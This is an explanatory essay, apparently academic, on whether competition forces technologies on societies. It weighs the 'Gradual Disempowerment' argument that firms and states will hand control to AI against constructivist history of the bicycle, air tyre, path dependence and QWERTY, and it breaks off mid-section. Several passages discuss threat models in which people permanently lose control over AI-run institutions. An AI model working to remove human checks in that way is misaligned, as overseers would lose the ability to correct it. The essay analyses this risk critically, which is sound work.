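# Does competition force technologies on us? Constructivist critiques of technological and competitive determinism

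## What does it mean to say that competition forces a technology on us?

Competitive determinism is the view that competition leaves firms or states no real choice but to adopt whatever gives them an advantage. On this view, a firm adopts a machine it dislikes, or a government a weapon it dreads, because a rival will. The view is part of an older dispute over technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most sociologists and historians of technology reject that doctrine, at least in its pure form, and point to the politics, interests and accidents that influenced what people built and used. In the 2020s the dispute extended to artificial intelligence (AI), and some writers now argue that competition will push people to hand control to machines, whatever they would prefer.

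*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version of that argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on them. Labour receives around 60% of American GDP and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so firms have to attract workers and please buyers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas and customs depend on people to hold them and pass them on. If AI systems take over these roles, even without rebelling, ordinary people will lose much of the influence they now have without deliberately exercising it.

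Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people with AI systems because the systems will make better and faster decisions about investment, supply and the use of resources. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Once managers expect a task to be automated, they stop training people for it, which makes automation more likely. States face similar pressure from other states in defence, economic planning and diplomacy. In culture, the pressure falls on individuals, because when AI systems carry much of conversation and entertainment, a person who avoids them loses touch with other people. Each of these decisions can be sensible for whoever makes it. Decision-makers give little weight to the combined loss of human influence, because one firm's restraint would barely change it.

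Not all of these incentives come from rivalry. Kulveit and colleagues also note that governments may like AI officials because such officials do not build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler who automates the police for that reason has made a political choice, and would have the same reason without a rival abroad. Competition is therefore only part of their case, though it seems to be the part that leaves the least room to refuse the technology.

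Other writers make stronger claims about competition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators, and that failing to adopt them may look irresponsible. The start-up Mechanize went further in a 2025 essay, calling full automation of the economy inevitable.

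### The four premises

The claim that rivalry forces people to delegate control to AI has four premises: rivalry is intense, delegating gives a large advantage, those who hold back either lose or copy those who delegate, and rivals cannot change the rules in time. To delegate control is to let an AI system decide and act without a person who can check and reverse what it does.

Rivalry is intense in the required sense only if a firm or state could lose something it cannot do without, soon enough to affect its present decisions. Many organisations do not face that risk. A water company with a legal monopoly or a ministry with a guaranteed budget can be slow for decades and survive. Rivals must also compete on things that AI improves. If customers choose a private school for its teachers, cheaper automated lessons do little to help a competitor.

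The premise about advantage is easy to misread because using AI and delegating control to it are separate steps with different gains. Suppose an insurer's staff settle 100 claims a day unaided and 900 when they check an AI system's drafts, while the system alone settles 1,000. Competition would push the insurer very hard to adopt the system, but much less hard to remove the staff. Keeping them means paying their wages and settling a tenth fewer claims than the system could alone, but they catch mistakes. If mistakes are expensive enough, keeping the staff is the competitive choice. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the gain from removing people to be large. They expect it to be, arguing that firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall well behind because AI labour will be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to follow. Evidence that AI raises output does not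 establish this forecast, which is about the value of removing the human check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI systems, and only later with AI systems acting alone. The argument depends heavily on how long that first stage lasts.

Holding back must also carry a penalty. Customers, investors or enemies have to notice the difference and act on it, or the laggards have to see what the leaders are doing and imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not." Much depends on how long "eventually" is. An advantage in one activity can be outweighed by the many other things that make a firm succeed or fail, and if the penalty takes thirty years to arrive, those who hold back have that long to do something else.

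Firms and states can escape a race they all dislike if they can bind one another through law, treaty or professional standards before the damage is done. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they can. Employers of human workers must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs, and regulators may adapt too slowly to close the gap. If a rule requires firms to give up a large gain, they have an equally large motive to evade it. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying. And if only some countries show restraint, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

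None of this proves that binding rules are impossible, but the belief that they are has already reached legislators. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued on similar grounds that attempts to pause it were unfeasible, though his doubt is only weak evidence that legislation could not do so.

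The four premises must all hold in the same industry over the same years. The argument fails for restaurants, however fierce their rivalry, if they gain little from delegation. It also fails for air traffic control, even if the gain there is large, when no competitor can take the traffic away. Kulveit and colleagues make a more careful claim than the common summary of their view suggests. They describe what is likely by default, propose oversight rules and taxes on AI revenue (though they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps), and say explicitly that intervention is still possible. Readers arrive at the stronger claim that nobody has a choice only by dropping these qualifications.

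### Technological determinism, hard and soft

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, gave one of the clearest statements of technological determinism. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill brings a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist, and found two claims in it. The first is that technology develops in a fixed order, and the second is that a given technology imposes particular social relations on the people who use it.

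Heilbroner saw some truth in both claims. He gave three reasons to think that technologies develop in a fixed order: inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps, and informed people can predict roughly what will become possible. His explanation was that a society can build only what its knowledge and workmanship allow. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful engine required large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner also thought that technology shaped social relations, since the steam-mill needed workers who came to one place at set hours and managers to supervise them. He predicted that the computer would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", though he declined to say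 whether the owner would be a capitalist or a commissar.

He did not claim to have proved that inventions follow a fixed order, and admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question. His own examples also show that the order in which inventions become possible does not determine which of them a society will use. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but did not catch on in either country because government interest or market demand was lacking. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder them.

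Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. In hard determinism, technology follows its own course and determines the shape of society. In the soft version, society and technology influence each other, but technology is still a powerful constraint that limits the range of likely societies without narrowing it to one.

Writers have meant several other things by the word. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of technological determinism:

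- **Laws of nature.** Given the state of technology and the laws of nature, only one future course of social change is possible, and human wishes make no difference to it.
- **Unintended consequences.** Technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or chose, so that events escape their makers' control.
- **Norms of efficiency.** People judge everything by efficiency and productivity and set political and ethical standards aside, so that technology appears to run itself.

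Bimber held that only the sense based on laws of nature should be called determinism. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, objects that hardly anyone has believed in this kind of determinism, so the strict definition excludes nearly all the theories people argue about. Swer is right about how the term is used, but Bimber's list is still useful because each sense calls for a different reply. An unforeseen outcome shows that people failed to predict it, but not that they had no alternative. A norm of efficiency can weaken if people come to care more about something else.

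Competitive determinism doesn't fit any of the three exactly, because it adds rivalry as a cause. A factory owner may care about craft, jobs, or safety. But if a competitor who cares only about cost can take her customers, she can't keep the old method unless she persuades all her competitors to keep it too, at roughly the same time. This makes the competitive version harder to dismiss than a supposed inner logic of machines, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, has built a theory of technological change on it. The competitive version is also more open to challenge, because anyone can question whether the rivalry in a particular case is as fierce as the argument requires.

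Heilbroner argued in 1967 that technology came to look like an impersonal force under a market system in which commercial considerations governed both invention and adoption. The ideology of laissez-faire also held back the political control that might have softened the results. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular historical period, and would remain one until the public had far more control over technology. On this account, competitive pressure is real, but it comes from an institution, the market, and people have changed institutions before.

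Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of determinism. He argues that their scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, in which AI weakens human influence and so clears the way for more AI, and that strikes, political movements and sudden changes in public feeling hardly appear in it. The criticism is only partly right, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation, and they explain why they expect each to lose force as human labour loses its value. But they do not consider in any detail a society that sees the danger early and fights over it while withholding labour still gives its workers power. The label of determinism also doesn't quite fit, because competition between organisations drives the change in their account, and the machines have no momentum of their own.

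### What constructivists deny

Constructivism is the view that social groups, interests and circumstances decide what a technology becomes and whether it is used. Its supporters study the history of particular machines and find disputes, abandoned versions and bargains where a later observer sees steady improvement. They find, as *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* puts it, that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to introduction. The view does not imply that a society can have any technology it likes. The definition of constructivism in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes the point that existing political, cultural and moral norms limit the possible uses of a technology, and so limit the freedom to shape it.

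Denying that competition forces a technology on us can mean denying that a society must adopt the technology at all, or denying that the technology must take one particular form. The two denials are often made together, but they are separate. In a footnote to his essay, Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting. He uses the count to argue that inventions arrive in clusters and so cannot be a matter of chance, which supports the idea that human flight was coming in some form. But the count also leaves 21 candidates for that form. Someone could accept that every large state was bound to acquire aircraft and still deny that it was bound to acquire the aircraft it did.

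The AI claim is vulnerable to both denials, but in different ways. Cases where people refused a useful technology are evidence about whether rivalry leaves people a choice. Examples of people redesigning a technology matter to the AI claim only if some form of AI can be competitive while still letting a person check and reverse its decisions.

### Whether, when, in which form and on whose terms

Adopting a technology therefore involves at least four separate questions: whether people adopt it, when, in which form, and on whose terms. For example, a teenager whose friends arrange everything by phone can seem to have hardly any choice about owning a smartphone, which is a mild kind of competitive pressure. The timing is more open, since parents can give a child a first phone at nine or at fifteen. The form also varies, from a smartphone full of social media apps to a flip phone that makes calls.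 The terms concern who decides how and where the phone may be used, and who bears any harm it causes.

Fast Company Middle East uses smartphones to argue against claims that AI is inevitable. Smartphones seemed a fact of life for about fifteen years. Then evidence that they harm teenagers' mental health began to emerge, school districts across the United States started to ban them, and some adults went back to simpler phones. The outlet concludes that what seemed fixed could be altered. But the changes were mostly to how people use smartphones, since pupils banned from using them during the school day still own them. The example is therefore compatible with determinism about whether people adopt smartphones.

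The same care is needed with AI. A company may have no realistic choice about whether to use AI but a wide choice about everything else, including whether to wait two years for better testing, whether the system drafts decisions or carries them out, who may switch it off, and who pays for its errors. Evidence of competitive pressure often shows only that firms must use AI somehow, while the fear Kulveit and colleagues describe is mainly about the form AI takes and the terms on which people live with it.

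### What counts as delegation

Automated trading is an example of delegation. A program reads prices and places orders in fractions of a second, with nobody reviewing each order, and the trades are usually final by the time a trader sees them. People at the firm still choose the strategy, set limits on losses and can shut the program down, so they have delegated individual trades without giving up control of the business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it exists at different levels and always belongs to someone in particular. By this definition, a trading firm may gain control by delegating, if the program meets the firm's goals more reliably than its staff did, while the regulator watching the market loses some.

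A politician who relies on AI advice is a borderline case of delegating control. Kulveit and colleagues imagine legislators who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law says. The legislators still vote and can vote no. Such reliance need not be harmful, and *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deference from disempowerment because people often defer to others properly. Whether the legislators have delegated control depends on what they can do in practice. If they have the time and knowledge to find a flaw in a bill, and could govern for a while without the advice, they are using an adviser. If they can check one AI system only by asking another, and would not dare to overrule either, they have delegated the decision even though they still vote.

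*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the serious danger further along the same line, at the point where people keep formal authority but have permanently lost any realistic means of changing the objectives and rules. Before that point, delegation is ordinary and reversible. A rule that a human must sign every decision is therefore weak evidence of how much control an organisation has kept, unless we also know how long signatories have to read the file and what happens if they refuse to sign.

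## How do social groups decide what a technology becomes?

The best-known constructivist method for studying a machine is the social construction of technology, or SCOT. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) set it out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* and illustrated it with the bicycle, which came in many rival shapes in the 1880s. They asked how one of those shapes became "the bicycle" while the others became curiosities. Their question is mainly about the form a technology takes, but their account of the air-filled tyre also includes a small, clear case of competition leaving people little choice.

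### The same kinds of cause for success and failure

Pinch and Bijker took their first rule from the sociology of science. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For example, some physicists once believed in N-rays, which do not exist. Under Bloor's rule, a historian may not blame that belief on human weakness while explaining the belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist. In both cases she has to find out who made the claim, who accepted it and why.

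Applied to machines, the rule means that historians cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked and its rivals did not. Somebody judged that the winner worked, and the historian has to find out whose standard they used. The lecture notes *The Social Construction of Technology* (Keel, 2016) give the example of Bakelite, an early plastic. Manufacturers ignored it until after the First World War, when sellers dumped surplus phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete with natural materials. On this account, the phenol surplus made Bakelite competitive without any improvement in the plastic itself.

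The rule also guards against hindsight. Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the rear wheel, so it looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially. Some of the "safety ordinaries", high-wheeled bicycles modified to be safer, did go into commercial production, though later histories treat them as amusing mistakes. A manufacturer who went by sales at the time could easily have chosen a design that didn't last.

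The rule is a good research habit, but it would be a mistake to read it as a ban on mentioning performance. Pinch and Bijker mention performance themselves, since their account of the air tyre depends on how fast it was.

### One machine, two meanings

A relevant social group is a set of people who share one understanding of what an artefact is for and what is wrong with it. Its members may belong to an army or a company, or may never have met. They may also oppose the artefact. Pinch and Bijker include "anti-cyclists" among the groups relevant to the bicycle, and quote a cycling clergyman who complained that people threw stones at him and thrust sticks into his wheels.

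The researcher lists the groups, then each group's problems with the machine, then the available solutions to each. A difficulty counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one, and the solution need not be technical. Victorian convention kept women off high-wheelers but allowed them tricycles. Designers could build a lower machine, but people could also come to accept women in trousers. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Five years later a reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, remarked on how many of the new low-wheeled bicycles were suitable for ladies.

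The high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, had pedals fixed to its front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn of the pedals. At the same pedalling rate, a 56-inch wheel was 40% faster than a 40-inch one. Most riders were young men with money and nerve, among them clerks, schoolmasters and dons, who rode for sport. They wanted speed, so makers gave them bigger wheels. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last high-wheelers, had a 56-inch wheel.

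Women and older men considered the high-wheeled bicycle unsafe. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the big wheel, with very little weight behind him, so a brick in the road could stop the wheel and throw him over the handlebars. Designers who took this as the problem to solve lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878, or drove the rear wheel with a chain, as Lawson did. The chain also made speed possible without a dangerous height, because a large enough sprocket at the pedals turns a small wheel more than once for each turn of the pedals.

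Different groups see different problems and uses in the same artefact, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. They even argue that the high-wheeler bicycle was two artefacts, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine", each with its own descendants. They were answering the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who thought it easy to show that television means different things to different people, but much harder to show that people could differ over what counts as a working television set.

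They meet the challenge only in part. The two groups disagreed about how much a fall mattered compared with speed, but they do not seem to have disagreed about what happened when a high-wheeler hit a stone. One former enthusiast admitted that only fairly young and athletic men could manage the machine. The difference in priorities was enough to pull designers in two directions, so the story can be explained without treating the danger itself as a matter of opinion.

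Pinch and Bijker describe the safety bicycle as taking shape between 1879 and 1898, although histories often date it to 1884. They suggest that language gives a rough measure of how far the process had gone. Early on, anyone talking about a safety bicycle had to explain which kind. By 1898, the term alone meant a bicycle with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

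### Two ways to end a dispute

Closure is the point when people stop disputing a design and take one version for granted. According to Pinch and Bijker, it requires only that the groups concerned believe the original problem is solved, even if it isn't.

A debate over a technology can end through rhetorical closure, in which an argument or announcement settles the matter for the wider public although specialists can see its weaknesses. Pinch and Bijker's example from technology is an advertisement for the Facile bicycle, a safety ordinary, which promised "almost absolute safety". The Facile still had a 40- or 42-inch front wheel and seated the rider well forward, and engineers knew that both caused trouble. But Pinch and Bijker describe the advertisement only as an attempt to end the argument over safety, and give no evidence that it succeeded.

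Their example from physics is better. In 1967 Robert Dicke reported that the sun is wider at its equator than from pole to pole, which left room for rivals to Einstein's theory of gravity. By 1974 theorists had attacked the result in eighteen major papers. Henry Hill then published measurements that contradicted it. From then on, physicists cited Hill whenever the question came up, and nobody looked for flaws in his experiment.

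The other route is to redefine the problem, as happened with the air tyre. John Dunlop and his supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which troubled riders of the new low-wheeled bicycles because small wheels shake more on rough roads. Nearly every exhibitor of these bicycles had a rival device, usually springs in the frame, saddle or steering bar. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think vibration was a problem for them. Most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity. A reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition expected it to lose air and slip on muddy roads, and thought its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use. Members of the public laughed at the "sausage tyre".

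Then someone fitted the tyre to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at that too, until it outpaced every rival. Handicappers, the officials who set head starts, soon had to give riders on high-wheelers a considerable start against low-wheelers with air tyres, and before long no serious racer used anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre, but as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker leave out how the engineers came round, calling it another story. The omission is unfortunate because the engineers' objections, about slipping and leaking, were the ones that could not be settled by racing on a dry track.

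### What the races settled

Anyone who thinks that competition forces technologies on people will find a good deal to like in this story. Racers competed on the very thing that the tyre improved, the advantage was large, and everyone could see who had lost. Those who held out either lost or bought the tyre. The head starts were even a change in the rules to protect the losing side, and they did not protect it for long. Nor did persuasion have much to do with the tyre's success on the track. The crowd was hostile, and the tyre won anyway. (The bicycles in these handicap races also differed in wheel size and drive, so the tyre may not deserve all the credit.)

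But speed decided the matter only because people had made it the test. Pinch and Bijker point out that this was neither natural nor logically necessary. Riders could have cared more about comfort or safety, and racing on a track is a poor guide to how a tyre performs on ordinary roads. A long race over muddy lanes might have favoured a different tyre, at least until someone stopped air tyres from slipping.

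It is less clear why people who never raced accepted the result. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, complain that Bijker, in a later book on the bicycle, writes of the rhetorical power of speed without explaining what makes rhetoric powerful. People who had tried the tyre said that it gave a very comfortable ride, so the races may have drawn attention to it and comfort may have persuaded people to buy it. If so, speed never really replaced vibration as the problem the tyre solved for the public, and the case for closure by redefinition is weaker for them than for the racers.

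Competitive pressure can therefore be real and still depend on a test that people chose. How much freedom people have to choose a technology depends on who sets the test and how easily they can change it. Race organisers could have barred air tyres or given them a separate class. In a market, customers, courts and regulators all set part of the test. For example, if a regulator fined insurers heavily for each wrongly refused claim, letting an AI system settle claims unchecked could become unprofitable. The test is harder to change in war because the enemy sets much of it, and ruling out a weapon requires the enemy's agreement.

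### Power and missing groups

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the whole approach in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that constructivists explain where technologies come from but pay almost no attention to how they affect people afterwards. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A technology may do the most harm to people who had no say in its design, and a researcher who follows the arguments among makers and buyers may never come across those people.

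Pinch and Bijker's account is a little broader than this suggests, since it includes women whom convention kept off the high-wheeler and villagers who wanted no bicycles at all. But manufacturers wanted the women's money, and the villagers could resist with sticks and stones, whereas Winner's objection concerns people who have neither money nor force. On consequences, a defender can reply that a design's origin and its effects are separate subjects, and that a scholar may study only one. This is a fair division of labour, but it means that SCOT explains less about the terms on which a technology is adopted, including who bears the harm.

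Klein and Kleinman trace the problem of missing groups to Bijker's method. Bijker recommends asking a few participants which groups matter and continuing from there until the list is complete. If everyone involved has excluded or forgotten a group, the researcher will probably miss it too. Bijker advises researchers to use judgement. Klein and Kleinman also compare two versions of the bicycle history. The one Bijker wrote with Pinch centres on two groups of potential customers, while his 1995 book gives manufacturers a larger part and adds Parliament, advertising and ideas about the sexes. They ask whether the longer list makes a better explanation, and there is no obvious way to tell.

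Their other main complaint is about power. Pinch and Bijker draw the groups in a ring around the artefact, as if all had equal influence over it. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, makes the same objection about the bicycle. Women and wealthy young men did not have equal power in Victorian society, yet Pinch and Bijker do not say how many women cycled or which classes they came from. Without such facts, SCOT can describe which group's view of a machine prevailed but has trouble explaining why. Klein and Kleinman would look for the explanation in social structures, meaning formal and informal rules that give some people more resources and options than others. Patents are a simple example. In his history of electric lighting, Bijker reports that the Edison company was strong because of its patents, but he does not ask why a patent gives strength or who can afford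 to defend one.

Stewart Russell had made a similar criticism earlier. In their reply, *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, Pinch and Bijker claimed to have no serious disagreement with his general approach. Bijker later added the idea of a technological frame, the shared goals, theories, rules of thumb and testing procedures that guide how a group thinks about an artefact. People working within a frame overlook some options, so the idea does allow for constraint. Klein and Kleinman welcome it as a first step but find Bijker's treatment of power too vague, and think it comes too late in his book to help much.

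The critics seem right about power, but accepting their point makes it harder to use SCOT against competitive determinism. Klein and Kleinman describe structures as confronting people, at any given moment, as "external and constraining". Market competition fits that description well. A manufacturer in 1895 had to deal with rival manufacturers just as it had to deal with patent law. An account that includes structure must therefore include competitive pressure too, and evidence from each case has to show how strong that pressure was.

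### The quarrel over the facts

In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton argued in *Technology and Culture* that Pinch and Bijker had relied on unreliable secondary histories and had got parts of the bicycle's development wrong. Bijker and Pinch replied in the same journal that factual errors about the bicycle did not invalidate their approach.

Cycling history does give grounds for Clayton's suspicion. According to *Bicycle Histories, they have a past, but do they have a future?* (2016), a review of recent books and an exhibition, the early writers were cyclists who wanted to make their pastime respectable and to prove the latest machine superior to all earlier ones. Some people credited false inventors out of national pride, and later writers repeated the claims. Pinch and Bijker's diagram of the traditional history includes bicycles attributed to Kirkpatrick Macmillan and to Guilmet.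 According to the review, there is no convincing evidence for Macmillan's, and the chain-driven machine linked with Guilmet's name, supposedly from 1870, is probably a fake. If genuine, it would have been an excellent example for Pinch and Bijker of a safety bicycle that everyone ignored for a decade. They drew the diagram in order to criticise it, however, so the errors are not all theirs.

How much this matters depends on how SCOT is used. Pinch and Bijker say that the model is primarily heuristic, meaning that it helps researchers notice things, and a wrong date doesn't make the questions it raises less useful. But constructivists need true cases to refute determinism. The air tyre is the only technical example of closure by redefinition in the 1984 paper, and it fails as an example if the races did not happen roughly as described.

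### Form, terms and the question of going without

The later history of bicycle tyres adds to the evidence from the 1880s bicycle that the form of a technology is open. The cycling historian Rubenson describes the single-tube tyre, in which makers fused the outer casing and inner tube into one piece and usually glued it to a wooden rim. It dominated the American market from the end of the 1890s to the 1930s but was almost unknown elsewhere. Europeans also rode on air-filled tyres, but of a different kind. Competition may therefore have made some kind of air-filled tyre hard to avoid while leaving the choice between kinds open for decades. Rubenson connects the single-tube tyre with the early decline of American cycling. If that connection is correct, a poor design can also last a long time.

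Closure does not have to be permanent. The safety bicycle had kept much the same shape since the early twentieth century. In the 1970s, Rosen recounts, a small group of riders in Marin County, California, began racing down Mount Tamalpais on old Schwinn children's frames, which were sturdy and reminded them of their childhoods. They added motorcycle brake levers and the fattest tyres they could find. The frames' shallow angles put the rider's weight well back, which helped on fast descents but made climbing harder. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest had to steer over small logs, so designers made them frames with steeper angles. By about 1989 most makers had settled on angles much steeper than those of the first Californian bikes.

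Even here, the riders did not decide everything. Mountain bikes took off commercially in 1982, and Charles Kelly, one of the riders who started the first company to sell them, thought the final requirement for mass production was a supply of complete sets of parts from component makers such as Shimano and SunTour. A group can reopen a design using whatever parts it has, but it needs manufacturers for the new version to spread.

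The bicycle case is less informative about the terms on which people use a technology. The history of women cyclists shows that the rules on who may use a machine, and in what clothes, can change along with the machine or separately from it. But it offers little evidence about who pays for accidents or who can stop a technology that harms them, the terms that matter most when a firm hands decisions to an AI system.

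The history of the bicycle is a reason to expect more than one workable form of AI, but it isn't evidence that forms with a human check would keep up with those without one. The low-wheeled bicycle became competitive with the high-wheeler because a chain made it fast without the height. That history doesn't show whether anything could similarly speed up human oversight of AI without removing the person.

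SCOT is least informative about whether people could have gone without a technology altogether. Pinch and Bijker studied people who were arguing about which bicycle to have, and a researcher who picks a case for its lively disputes will naturally find that people had options. To learn whether rivals could have refused a technology, one would have to compare those who adopted it with those who did not, and wait long enough for any penalty to appear. Dafoe makes the broader argument that small-scale studies cannot refute patterns that appear only on a large scale. In the bicycle case, only racing allows such a comparison, and the racers who refused the air tyre lost. Someone who kept a high-wheeler for Sunday rides faced no new penalty. The closest parallel to a firm that declines to delegate to AI would be a manufacturer who went on selling solid tyres, but the 1984 account centres on riders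 and so does not follow what happened to such firms.

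## Can chance events lock in a technology that is not the best?

The single-tube bicycle tyre dominated the American market for more than thirty years, while cyclists elsewhere hardly used it. If a better tyre existed, a competitive market ought to have driven the single-tube out sooner. In the 1980s economists worked out how an inferior technology could survive in such a market. Some technologies become more valuable as more people use them, so one that gets ahead early, even by luck, can stay ahead of a better one. Economists call this path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small accidental ones. It can end in lock-in, where no single adopter would gain by switching to an alternative.

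### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. One reason is learning. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once designers had experience of real flights. Another reason is compatibility. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, points out that a railway gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects with. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites become scarce.

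The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrated increasing returns with an island where people have just acquired cars and have no rule about which side to drive on. At first they use both sides. Once rather more of them happen to keep left, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone uses it. Nobody could have predicted the side from the drivers' preferences, because they had none, and a chance event such as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

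### Arthur's model

Arthur turned this idea into a model, publishing its best-known version in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each chooses whichever technology pays better at that moment and then keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. An observer knows everything about this market except the adopters' order of arrival, so to the observer each new adopter is equally likely to be either type.

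Suppose R-type adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, S-type adopters value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. Each R-type adds one to A's lead, and each S-type subtracts one. When A leads by 20, its popularity is worth 2 points, which cancels an S-type's preference for B. If people facing a tie follow their own taste, the next S-type still chooses B. At a lead of 21, the next S-type chooses A, and so does everybody afterwards. B wins in the same way if it gets 21 ahead. Mathematicians call these points of no return absorbing barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with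 increasing returns* gives the general rule that A wins once its lead exceeds the S-types' preference for B divided by the value each adopter adds, which here is 2 divided by 0.1, or 20.

If A and B start level, each has an equal chance of winning, and one of them reaches its barrier after 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. If that happens at the 441st adoption, the winner has 231 adopters and the loser 210, so the market is permanently locked in even though it looks almost evenly split. If the first seven adopters all happen to be R-types, A's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds.

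In this example the two technologies are equally good, so it does no harm if chance determines which one wins. But suppose everyone values B at 1 point more than before. R-types now value A at 10 and B at 9, and S-types value A at 8 and B at 11. B needs a lead of only 11 to win over the R-types, while A needs a lead of 31 to win over the S-types. A still wins 11 times in 42, or about 26% of the time, even though adopters would be better off on average if they all used B.

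Arthur's 1989 paper also includes a table in which all adopters are alike and the worse technology wins without any luck. The first adopter would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and yields more once there are over 30 adopters. (Gains of 0.1 per adopter for A and 0.3 for B would produce this pattern.) The first adopter takes A. The second compares a slightly improved A with a B that nobody has tried and also takes A, as does everyone who follows. At those rates, someone who arrives after a hundred others gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the others had chosen B.

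Lock-in is also expensive to correct, and the cost rises with time. In the example with equal technologies, when A leads by 21, an S-type prefers it by only 0.1, and a subsidy of 0.2 for B would change the decision. After another hundred adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing technology have no effect at that stage, while a large enough one shifts the whole market and drives out the former winner. A government would therefore find it hard to keep both technologies in use.

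These results depend on returns continuing to rise. Arthur noted that both technologies may survive if the benefits of learning run out. They may also survive if users' circumstances differ enough. For example, cotton manufacturers used both ring frames and spinning mules until the 1920s because the mule, though less efficient, could spin a wider range of cotton.

Arthur concluded from the model that if a technology improves with use, it may be superior because it won, whereas historians tend to look for reasons why the winner was superior. He thought that petrol cars gained their decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He suggested that an equally developed steam car might have been preferable, though he advised caution about engineers' claims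 of this kind.

The model is less closely related to competitive determinism than it first appears. Arthur's technologies compete for users, but the users don't compete with one another. An R-type who buys A takes no customers from anybody and makes A better for the next buyer. In competitive determinism, firms adopt a technology for fear of losing to those who already have it. Arthur also assumed that everyone needs a machine and buys a new one when the old one fails. His conclusions are therefore about which form of the technology people adopt, not whether or when they adopt it.

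### The typewriter keyboard

The theory became famous through the case of the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. They hit the paper from underneath, so the typist could not see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout, which put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row, so a salesman could type the words quickly to impress customers.

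QWERTY typewriters sold slowly. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States, and rival makers were finding ways to build typewriters without typebars. Some of these machines had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, has the letters to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

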